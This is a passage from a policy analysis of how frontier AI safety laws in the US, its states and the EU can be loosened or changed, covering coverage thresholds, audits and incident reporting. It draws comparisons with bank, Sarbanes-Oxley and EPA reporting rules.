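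The new version would also override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The July bill would have barred states from adding their own audit or reporting duties on catastrophic risk. Under the new version, Illinois could keep its audit if it were stricter than the federal one, and California could pass the verification scheme its experts recommended. Northlake would lose much of the benefit of a single national standard, since it could face a strict federal law and even stricter state laws.

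Other members want to go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, as did the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards, independent verification and fines for companies that fail to meet the standards.

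None of this is law, and Democrats have too few votes to pass it alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 67 votes in the Senate (11 more than they have) and 290 in a full House (31 more). Crowell & Moring expect the split between Congress and the White House to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

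The election result is also a weaker mandate for safety testing than it may look. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question did not separate the two. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills.

The states may act sooner than Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues note that many candidates promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, so state legislators, too, may have less time for frontier safety. Still, a company that lobbied against the July version of the FRONTIER Act could now face a stricter bill in Congress and new laws in several states.

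### How often cost was the reason

The table gives the time from the signing, passage or proposal of each rule, unless it says otherwise.

| Rule | How it changed | Time taken | Stated reason | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and its reporting duty | A new president revoked it | 15 months | Burden on companies | The statute behind the survey; the 10^26 threshold |
| US AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Secretary changed its mission | 19 months after its creation | Regulation and "censorship" limited innovators | Voluntary testing and the budget, but not publication |
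| California SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it and later signed a narrower law | 1 month to the veto, another 12 to the new law | It chose models by size, not by risk | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | The governor and legislature amended it | 9 months | Vague duties | Safety plans, 72-hour incident reports |
| Colorado AI Act | The legislature delayed and then replaced it | 2 years | Complex compliance, harm to innovation | Notices |
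| EU high-risk duties | The EU postponed them | 8 months from the Commission's proposal | Late standards, administrative costs | The duties themselves, with later dates; frontier duties unchanged |
| State AI laws generally | A presidential order set up lawsuits and a funding penalty | 10 weeks after SB 53 | Costly, inconsistent rules | All three frontier laws |
| State frontier laws | Members of Congress proposed to override them | Not passed | A patchwork of state rules | All three frontier laws |
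| Australia's proposed guardrails | The government dropped them, then promised other rules | About 1 year to drop them, another to return | Risk of chilling innovation | Voluntary guidance |

Officials directly named the cost or burden of compliance in four of the nine cases: Order 14110, Colorado, the EU and the December 2025 order. In most of the others, they cited innovation, vagueness or a patchwork of rules. These are partly complaints about cost, because companies need more lawyers to interpret vague rules and more paperwork to comply with several sets of them. But officials who cite innovation may mean that a rule will slow companies down or scare off investors, and a cheaper audit would not address that concern.

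The evidence for the cost argument is weakest for frontier models. At Northlake's staff rate, the hours that BIS expected its reporting rule to take would cost the whole industry $1.25 million a year. Even the highest outside estimate would total only $12.2 million if 15 companies had to report, and each of them would already have spent far more than that on computing. However, the White House may have had in mind the many provisions of Order 14110 other than the reporting requirement.

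The December 2025 order has a similar problem, because it treats a discrimination law that could affect thousands of employers and a transparency law for a dozen AI developers as parts of the same burden. Together, state AI laws could well be costly, since there are many and some apply to ordinary businesses. But replacing the three frontier laws with a single federal one would save Northlake only about $50,000 on its safety framework.

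Europe had a better case. The standards were verifiably late, and without them companies would have had to guess how to comply and perhaps do the work twice. This justified some delay, but the Commission's estimate of €5 billion adds little to the argument, because most of the package it covers is unrelated to the high-risk duties. In Colorado, a burden on small businesses was plausible but could not be measured, because nobody had yet complied with the law.

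In nearly all these cases, politicians changed the rules before the main duties began, so they relied on cost forecasts, often from the companies that would have had to pay. Letting the rules run for a year would have given legislators real invoices and staff hours to argue about, but it would also have made companies pay for rules that might have been badly designed.

No legislature in the nine cases repealed a frontier safety statute that developers were already following. This is mildly reassuring for California's law and Europe's frontier duties, but the European duties have applied only since August 2025 and California's law only since January 2026. Neither has yet faced a newly elected government that opposes it.

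## Who can change the thresholds and the reporting duties

A government that opposes a frontier law can change the numbers and deadlines in it instead of repealing it. Suppose Northlake trained its largest model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a government raises the coverage threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26. Northlake is then no longer a frontier developer and no longer has to provide a safety framework, audit, release report or incident reports, although neither the company nor its model has changed.

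Lowering the threshold extends the rules to companies that had no reason to prepare for them. How easily the threshold can be raised or lowered depends on who has the power to change it.

### Who can move the coverage thresholds

| Law or bill | Who can change the thresholds | Procedure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block | Up or down |
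| California SB 53 | Legislature | New statute, after yearly recommendations from a state department | Up or down |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature | New statute; the regulator can recommend changes from January 2028 | Up or down |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature | New statute; the regulator can recommend changes from January 2029 | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Regulation, after public comment | Up only |

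The European Commission has the widest power of any body now in charge of a frontier law. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

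Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the Commission has a statutory duty to update the thresholds. But the Commission decides when an update is necessary, so the duty has little force if the Commission prefers to wait.

The Commission can also make exceptions for individual models. A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and can then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. These exceptions help correct errors caused by relying on a crude measure like computing power. They also let a company with good lobbyists seek an exception for its own model without having to change the rule for everyone.

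In California, officials can only recommend changes, which the legislature can adopt, change or ignore. The clause reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments until June 2026.

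Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change these definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would have been faster, but one elected official could have exempted a developer from the law or extended it to a new one. The final version makes the definitions slower to change, which protects the threshold from a hostile attorney general but also leaves it in place after it stops making sense.

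The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. A computing threshold does well at giving companies this notice, because they plan their computing in advance but learn what a model can do only after training it. It does worse on verification, because many developers keep their training figures private. The department will probably recommend a different computing threshold before it recommends a different kind of test.

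New York's regulator has more power than California's, but it probably can't change who the law covers. Davis Wright Tremaine says that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules "as needed" and that California grants no such power. But New York's thresholds are written into the statute, so a regulation that replaced 10^26 with another number would risk a lawsuit.

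Illinois has no dedicated review of its definitions. A separate bill in the General Assembly, *SB3312*, would have required a state department to recommend updates, as a California department does, but the Senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026. The act that passed only requires the emergency management agency to include any updates it recommends in its yearly report.

### A threshold that an official could only raise

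The FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under the U.S. House bill text, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending, but only Congress could lower them.

The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase would need a public comment period and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation. It would apply only to duties that arise after that date, so a developer would still be liable for earlier violations. A new administration could therefore loosen the law well within one term, but not immediately.

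Northlake is in the bill's top tier, with $12 billion of AI spending over three years. If the Under Secretary raised the top tier's spending threshold from $10 billion to $15 billion, Northlake would no longer need an adequacy assessment, which might save it several million dollars a year. Three years of 3% inflation would justify raising the threshold only to about $10.9 billion, which would keep Northlake in the tier. But the Under Secretary could also consider the changing cost of building models, which might justify a much larger increase.

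The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, which can conflict with its criteria for setting them. The Under Secretary would have to choose the levels that best cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those criteria would call for a lower threshold.

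It is unclear from the text whether a later Under Secretary could even cancel an increase. She could argue that repealing the regulation only restores the threshold Congress set, but a developer exempted by the increase could reply that she has no power to lower a threshold by any means.

The restriction is defensible because without it, an official could extend the law to small companies that Congress had decided to leave alone. Ripon Advance quotes the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, as saying that the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes its rulemaking power as narrow. But the restriction would let one official loosen the coverage rules, while tightening them would take an act of Congress.

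Raising the federal threshold could also leave a developer without state duties. If courts applied the July bill's ban on new state duties to developers the Under Secretary had released from federal duties, California could not impose new duties on them. Trahan's planned rewrite would reduce this risk by letting stricter state laws stand.

Even without that ban, a federal increase in the threshold would influence California. Its Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The legislature could still reject the recommendations.

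### Why a fixed computing threshold goes out of date

The thresholds need some revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 to become dangerously good at virology, and the computing needed for that skill level falls by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Operations needed for the same skill | Above the American threshold of 10^26? | Above the EU threshold of 10^25? |
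|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

By 2027, a developer could build a model with this dangerous skill without having any duties under the American laws. The lower European threshold would cover such models for about two years longer. To keep covering them, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

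The threefold rate is an assumption, and progress may be faster for some skills than for others. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model fell faster than this, but that price also depends on chips and competition, so it doesn't measure progress directly.

The definitions also leave out some of the computing that affects what a model can do. The American laws don't mention the computing a customer uses to make the finished model work longer on a problem. They also don't mention the computing that went into a larger model whose answers a developer uses as training data. A company could use a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations to teach a smaller one that might fall below the threshold.

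As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep" and gives it as the reason for California's yearly review. By Epoch AI's count, the American threshold covered about three known models in May 2026 and the European one about 18. Crowell & Moring cite projections that more than 200 models will exceed the American threshold by 2030.

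A threshold of 10^26 can therefore cover more models every year while missing more of the dangerous ones. Officials will want to raise it if they focus on the growing number of covered models, or lower it if they focus on what smaller models can do. Lowering the American threshold to the European level would have raised the number of covered models about sixfold in May 2026, though the revenue test would exempt small companies from the heavier duties.

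Where to set the threshold depends partly on the law's purpose. California's review is supposed to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If leading developers train with 10^28 operations in 2029, that aim supports a higher threshold, even if models trained with 10^26 are as dangerous as ever. A higher threshold is defensible if the law is mainly meant to give early warning, because new dangers appear first in the newest models and defenders may have had time to prepare for the older ones. It is harder to defend for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

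The states' $500 million revenue threshold also goes out of date, but only in a way that widens coverage. None of the three states adjusts it automatically for inflation, so the heavier duties will gradually reach smaller companies unless legislators act. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

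All three states set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Baker Botts notes that the incidents recently disclosed by leading laboratories involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Lawmakers therefore chose the figures without a real case to test them against.

The legislatures have kept control of these figures. California's yearly review covers the three definitions of models and developers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Regulators in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their states' acts.

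The wording of a threshold can matter as much as its number. If a model helped with 40 separate attacks that each killed two people, 80 people would die without any single incident reaching the threshold of 50. A legislature could close that gap by counting related incidents together, without changing the number.

The state laws count a model's "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would instead count any assistance that is not publicly available, and it would add cyber weapons to the list. A model that gave a beginner simple but unpublished advice on spreading a virus might therefore meet the federal definition but not the state one. Developers would have to assess more risks, although the number of deaths in the definition would stay the same.

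*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the EU's AI Act turned systemic risk into a legal category that is flexible but uncertain. The European Commission could interpret it more broadly or more narrowly without amending the act. That helps when a new kind of danger appears, but it gives companies less warning of a change than a legislative vote would.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

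Northlake can't use a figure of 50 deaths to decide what to do when its model scores badly on the virus test. The company needs a limit it can measure before anyone is hurt, and the state laws let it set its own.

Suppose Northlake's framework requires a filter if a model raises beginners' success at planning a virus by at least 20 percentage points. The next model raises it by 25 points. Northlake could add the filter, or it could change the limit to 30 points and release the model without one. It wouldn't need anyone's approval to change the limit, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

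The Illinois auditor would probably then check Northlake against the new limit. The attorney general could sue if the justification were materially false or misleading, but not because it was unconvincing. On a literal reading of the statutes, Northlake could change the limit on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. A court might hold that the published framework remains binding until the company publishes a new one, but this isn't explicit in the statutes.

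Developers need some freedom to revise their frameworks. Without it, they would have to keep running outdated tests for no benefit, and they would promise less because they could never withdraw a promise. But the state laws let developers weaken a limit as easily as improve a test, since either change requires only a new text and a justification.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. They list the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make that will shape how it manages risk for years. A more detailed framework would make a weakened limit easier to spot. But the state lacks broad rulemaking power, so to get more detail it would have to persuade developers or pass another law.

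The FRONTIER Act would move part of this power to the government. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them every year. The Under Secretary would also write the criteria for a "material" change, which developers must justify in public. A strict official could use these powers to demand more specific limits, while a lenient one could define material changes so narrowly that developers would have to explain few revisions.

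### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, included a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

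Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer stops while its competitors carry on, the less careful developers set the pace and the public may be no safer. It also argued that one company can't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and it separated the measures it would take by itself from those it recommended for the whole industry. The revision also gave the company new duties, including publishing roadmaps for its safety work and reporting regularly on risk.

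The argument about competitors has some merit. If Northlake stopped for six months and its rivals released equally dangerous models in the meantime, the pause would have protected few people. But a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close doesn't bind a company when competition is strongest and the company is most tempted to take risks. The size of a lead is also hard for outsiders to judge, because developers don't publish what their unreleased models can do.

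California's SB 53 would not have prevented this change. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for that law, but even if the pledge had been in that document, the company could have removed it as easily as Northlake could raise its limit. The legal duty to publish would have added little, because Anthropic published the revised policy anyway and journalists reported on it the same month.

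If Anthropic had kept the pledge in that document and then broken it, the state could have sued under the law for a penalty. A large developer therefore has to withdraw such a commitment openly instead of ignoring it, which gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object.

### How reporting duties can change

Reporting deadlines are set in statutes, so only a legislature can change them directly. Members of Congress have already changed a proposed deadline once. The Great American AI Act would have given developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Tech Times. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act proposed 72 hours instead.

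A regulator can still affect a deadline by deciding when the reporting period starts. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, Northlake has 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under the New York State Senate text, the period can also start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. If an engineer finds convincing evidence on Monday and the security team confirms it on Friday, the Illinois report is due on Thursday. In New York, the company might argue that it has until the following Monday, and the regulator's response would in practice set the deadline.

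Federal agencies could also affect state deadlines. A state can designate a federal reporting standard to replace its own, and that standard can be a guidance document, which an agency can usually rewrite without a vote or a comment period. If a federal agency lengthened its deadline from 72 hours to 30 days, New York's regulator would have to withdraw the designation. Until it did, a developer that followed the weaker federal guidance would count as complying with New York law.

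Incident reports are required to contain little, so regulators have room to add to them. New York's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether internal use of a model was involved. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the regulator can create "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after an incident, such as a full account of the causes a month later. A later regulator could repeal such a requirement by the same procedure, but could not drop the four items in the statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could also require additional information by regulation.

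Who receives a report affects whether anyone acts on it. New York developers will report to a financial regulator that has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. Illinois developers will report to an emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both states' acts require officials to review the reports, but they set no deadline and don't require officials to do anything afterwards. A government could therefore weaken the duty by cutting the staff who read the reports while continuing to collect them.

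The federal proposals also changed who would receive incident reports. The June draft would have sent them to both federal and state regulators. Under the July bill, developers would report to the Under Secretary, and a state's attorney general would receive the reports only after opting in.

The public would struggle to notice a change in how officials handle incident reports, because most of the information is confidential. New York and Illinois exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws. The public instead gets a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California (McGuireWoods, 2025), 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a dozen developers have one serious incident between them in a year, a regulator may be unable to describe it without revealing which company was involved. An official who wanted to publish less could give only a count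 and cite trade secrets or public safety as the reason.

The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer delay publishing a release report if it supplied the model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. The developer could send the report to the Under Secretary and wait to publish it until it released the model without those obligations. This makes sense for a model that only government cyber defenders use, but the public would not know how many models were in use on these terms.

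The schedule for summaries of internal-use risks is the easiest part of the reporting duty to loosen. All three states let a large developer replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one. In New York, the developer requests the change and the regulator agrees to it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises clients to consider negotiating for less frequent summaries. California's law doesn't require the agency's agreement, as long as the developer specifies a reasonable schedule in writing.

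If each summary took Northlake 100 staff hours, moving from four a year to one would save it $75,000. The regulator might then learn about a dangerous internal model up to nine months later than under the quarterly schedule. Because the developer proposes the alternative schedule, the clause is much more likely to reduce the number of summaries than to increase it. The New York and Illinois acts don't require the regulator to announce such an agreement, so a quarterly duty could become a yearly one without the public finding out.

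## How similar rules in other fields have lasted

California's frontier AI law took effect only in January 2026, too recently to show whether such rules last. Older federal rules in banking, accounting and climate policy also use size thresholds, compulsory outside audits and yearly reports to a regulator. Politicians have loosened or tried to end each of these rules.

### The bank that outgrew its rules

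After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter federal standards. They had to hold more capital to absorb losses, keep enough cash or easily sold assets to survive a run, test themselves against hypothetical crises and plan for their own failure. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains that the 2018 law exempted banks with $50 billion to $100 billion outright and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019, the Fed sorted large banks into four categories, with lighter requirements for the smaller ones.

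Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mostly served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put most of its new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, the bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

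The Fed had been SVB's main supervisor, so it was investigating itself. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, oversaw the review, and staff who had not supervised SVB carried it out. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that its own supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been slow to make it fix the ones they found. Finally, it said its response to the 2018 law had contributed by lowering standards and making supervisors less assertive.

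The Federal Reserve then worked out what SVB would have faced under the old rules.

| Requirement | What applied to SVB | What the old rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test run by the Fed | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 |
| Stress tests run by the bank | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| Liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | No fixed minimum yet | A full minimum, which SVB would have missed in every month from March 2022 |
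| Paper losses on securities available for sale | Left out of capital | Counted, which would have cut capital by $1.9 billion |

SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets to meet the full liquidity minimum in February 2023. Its customers withdrew nearly three times that amount on the first day of the run, so the extra assets alone would not have saved it. The old rules could have helped more by exposing the problem earlier, because they required banks to publish their liquidity ratios every quarter. But SVB might also have held different assets or stayed smaller to avoid the rules, so it is impossible to calculate what would have happened. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the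 bank more resilient.

Critics of the review think it blamed the 2018 law too much. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*, from the think tank American Action Forum, instead blames inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. The law firm Davis Polk reads a separate report by the Fed's inspector general as blaming the lighter rules for weaker supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. But the bank-risk consultant Mayra Rodríguez Valladares (2023) told a Senate committee that the 2018 law had strongly influenced the Fed's 2019 rules. She quoted Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, telling bankers in 2018 that "the Congress wants to see action".

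Rising interest rates explain why SVB's securities lost value, but other banks faced the same rates. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would require SVB to fix the problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. They could have moved faster under the rules that remained. The change in the threshold therefore looks like a contributing cause of the failure, but slow supervision looks like a more direct one.

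The two causes are connected, though. The Fed found that supervisors did not want to be seen applying large-bank standards early "in light of policymaker directives". A political signal for lighter regulation affected how officials used powers the law had left intact. Officials in Illinois will have similar discretion when they read Northlake's audit report, since the act doesn't require them to do anything about a bad one.

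SVB also grew faster than its rules could phase in. Its assets averaged more than $100 billion by 2021, but its first Fed stress test was three years away. The state AI laws have a similar but shorter gap. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in February 2028 doesn't count as large until January 2029, and in Illinois the audit duty applies 90 days after that. The developer could release four models before then.

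A size threshold can also be irrelevant to a bank's failure. Signature Bank collapsed the same month as SVB, but most of the stricter standards would not have applied to it at any size because it had no holding company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

Five years earlier, Congress had settled the rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but the failures reopened the question. In April 2023, Barr promised to revisit the rules, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported.

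### The audit that small companies escaped

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, the checks that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls too. Illinois will require an outsider to assess the internal controls behind an AI developer's safety framework.

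The audit was expensive at first. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites research on companies that became subject to section 404(b) between 2004 and 2007. Their audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year they became subject to it, compared with about 8% for companies that were already covered. Part of the cost came from the audit method. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the act created to supervise auditors, issued its first standard for these audits in 2004 and replaced it in 2007 with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary.

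Small companies complained most. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported an earlier GAO finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had postponed the new audit required by section 404(b) for companies that small, so most of the gap must come from the fixed costs of an ordinary audit.

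The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Congress that costs would fall and that small companies needed no further delay before their managers' first reports, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox*. The SEC nevertheless kept postponing the auditor's part for small companies, and then politicians and regulators narrowed the duty in three steps:

- In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares.
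- In 2012, it exempted newly listed "emerging growth" companies for up to five years. The revenue limit for these is now $1.235 billion.
- In 2020, the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and less than $700 million in publicly held shares.

All three changes helped small or young companies. The largest companies have now had the audit for more than 20 years.

If the audit prevents mistakes, we would expect exempt companies to correct their accounts more often than others. SEC figures that GAO reproduces support this only weakly.

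| Type of company | Must it have the audit? | Share making a material correction, yearly average for 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, not newly listed | No | 2.5% |
| Medium-sized | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth | No | 4.0% |

Small exempt companies did about as well as medium-sized ones that paid for the audit. Emerging growth companies did worse, but they are generally younger and might make more mistakes even with the audit. In 2021, exempt companies were 49% of companies but made 77% of all corrections. Special purpose acquisition companies, which are shells that raise money to buy another business, made 60% of those corrections, so the 77% figure is misleading.

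The audit also often misses weak controls. Among companies that later corrected their accounts, auditors had warned of weak controls in 34% of cases, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before, and had approved the controls in the rest. These auditors had a settled standard, long experience and an inspector checking their work, none of which the first Illinois auditors will have.

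Exempt companies saved money, and one biotechnology company expected to put the roughly $1 million it saved into research. But several studies that GAO reviewed found that investors were more uncertain about newly listed companies with reduced disclosure, which raised those companies' cost of capital. Congress had also hoped the 2012 law would encourage more companies to go public, but GAO found it unclear whether the law had done so.

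In its 2025 report, GAO estimated the audit's cost by following 98 companies that lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees also rose by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared early, and by $47,000 the year after. In a second analysis that allowed for differences in revenue, GAO found that companies subject to the audit paid 19% more in audit fees than exempt ones. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies.

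Larger companies pay more in total but a much smaller share of their revenue. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, in which companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. A company with $1 billion in revenue that spends $1 million is spending 0.1% of its revenue, compared with 0.009% for a company with $20 billion that spends $1.8 million.

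The cost of the audit may also have risen without any change to the rules. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's evolving requirements. PCAOB officials said the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. One company is weak evidence, and Protiviti found that internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. Still, an auditor who expects an inspector to ask for more paperwork will do more of it. Illinois has no such inspector, so audit fees and quality there could fall instead.

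Exempting small companies did not end the argument over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that financial regulation has important indirect costs that may not depend on a company's size, and an exemption based on size would not remove those. Ho reports in *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* that the hearing's chair, Ann Wagner, asked whether the act's most burdensome provisions were "merely discouraging companies from ever going public".

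### The reports that keep getting postponed

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected yearly emissions reports from large industrial sites and fuel suppliers since 2011. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the program, proposed to remove 46 of its 47 industry categories and to suspend reporting for most of the remaining category, oil and gas, until 2034. The EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) puts the cost at $303 million a year for about 8,200 reporters, or roughly $37,000 each.

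EPA's legal argument draws on how it set up the programme. In a 2008 budget law, Congress told EPA to write a rule requiring reports from all sectors of the economy. When EPA issued the rule in 2009, it relied instead on section 114 of the Clean Air Act, a general power to collect information, and said it could have acted without Congress's instruction. EPA now argues that the budget laws funded the writing of a rule but did not require it to collect data indefinitely. It adds that section 114 covers only information that serves a purpose in the act, and that it has never written emissions standards for most of the industries that report. Even if a court rejects that reading, EPA argues, using section 114 is optional and its administrator no longer considers the data necessary.

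Oil and gas companies are a separate case because Congress wrote their reporting duty into the Clean Air Act in 2022, along with a charge on methane emissions. EPA did not claim it could abolish that duty. But Congress postponed the charge to 2034 in July 2025, and EPA proposed to suspend the reports until then.

The repeal was still not final in late October 2026, so the duty to report remains in force, but EPA has repeatedly moved the reporting date.

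| Emissions in | Original deadline | Deadline after EPA's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 October 2026, then 10 March 2027 |
| 2026 | 31 March 2027 | Unchanged |

EPA announced the first of these extensions in *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2024* (2025). The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for the delay to October 2026 (*EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*). EPA granted the latest extension on 14 October 2026 without inviting public comment beforehand. It said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments on the repeal, and that its electronic reporting system would not be ready by the October deadline. EPA has lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025 and has reorganised the office that runs the programme,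 according to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. An agency can therefore suspend a reporting duty in practice by not maintaining the software that companies need to meet it.

The courts have not stopped EPA's reporting delays so far. The Environmental Defense Fund sued over the first delay in March 2025, and also claimed that EPA had shut the reporting portal for more than a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Delay to Greenhouse Gas Reporting Deadline Draws Challenge* (2025). It filed again with another group in April and October 2026. EPA asked the court to pause the April case, according to the Climate Litigation Database. A seven-month delay may well end before a court can rule on it.

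Some of the businesses that file the reports have also asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme. The Republican senator Kevin Cramer and the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse urged EPA to withdraw the proposal because they worried about investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of American energy exports. Meanwhile, companies can't safely stop measuring their emissions, so they still pay part of the cost that EPA gives as one reason for abolishing the reporting duty.

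States have filled some of the gap. Colorado had relied on EPA's reporting system, and when the system wasn't ready, the state made its own forms and kept its deadline. State AI regulators could face the same problem if they accepted federal incident reports in place of state ones and the federal agency then stopped processing them. States can also delay their own rules. New York has announced that it won't enforce its first greenhouse gas reporting deadline of June 2027 until the end of that year.

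### How long laws and programmes survive

Political scientists have used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to look for patterns in how long many different laws last. They follow each law from the day it passes and estimate its chance of being changed in a given year if it has lasted until then. They can compare that chance under different political conditions.

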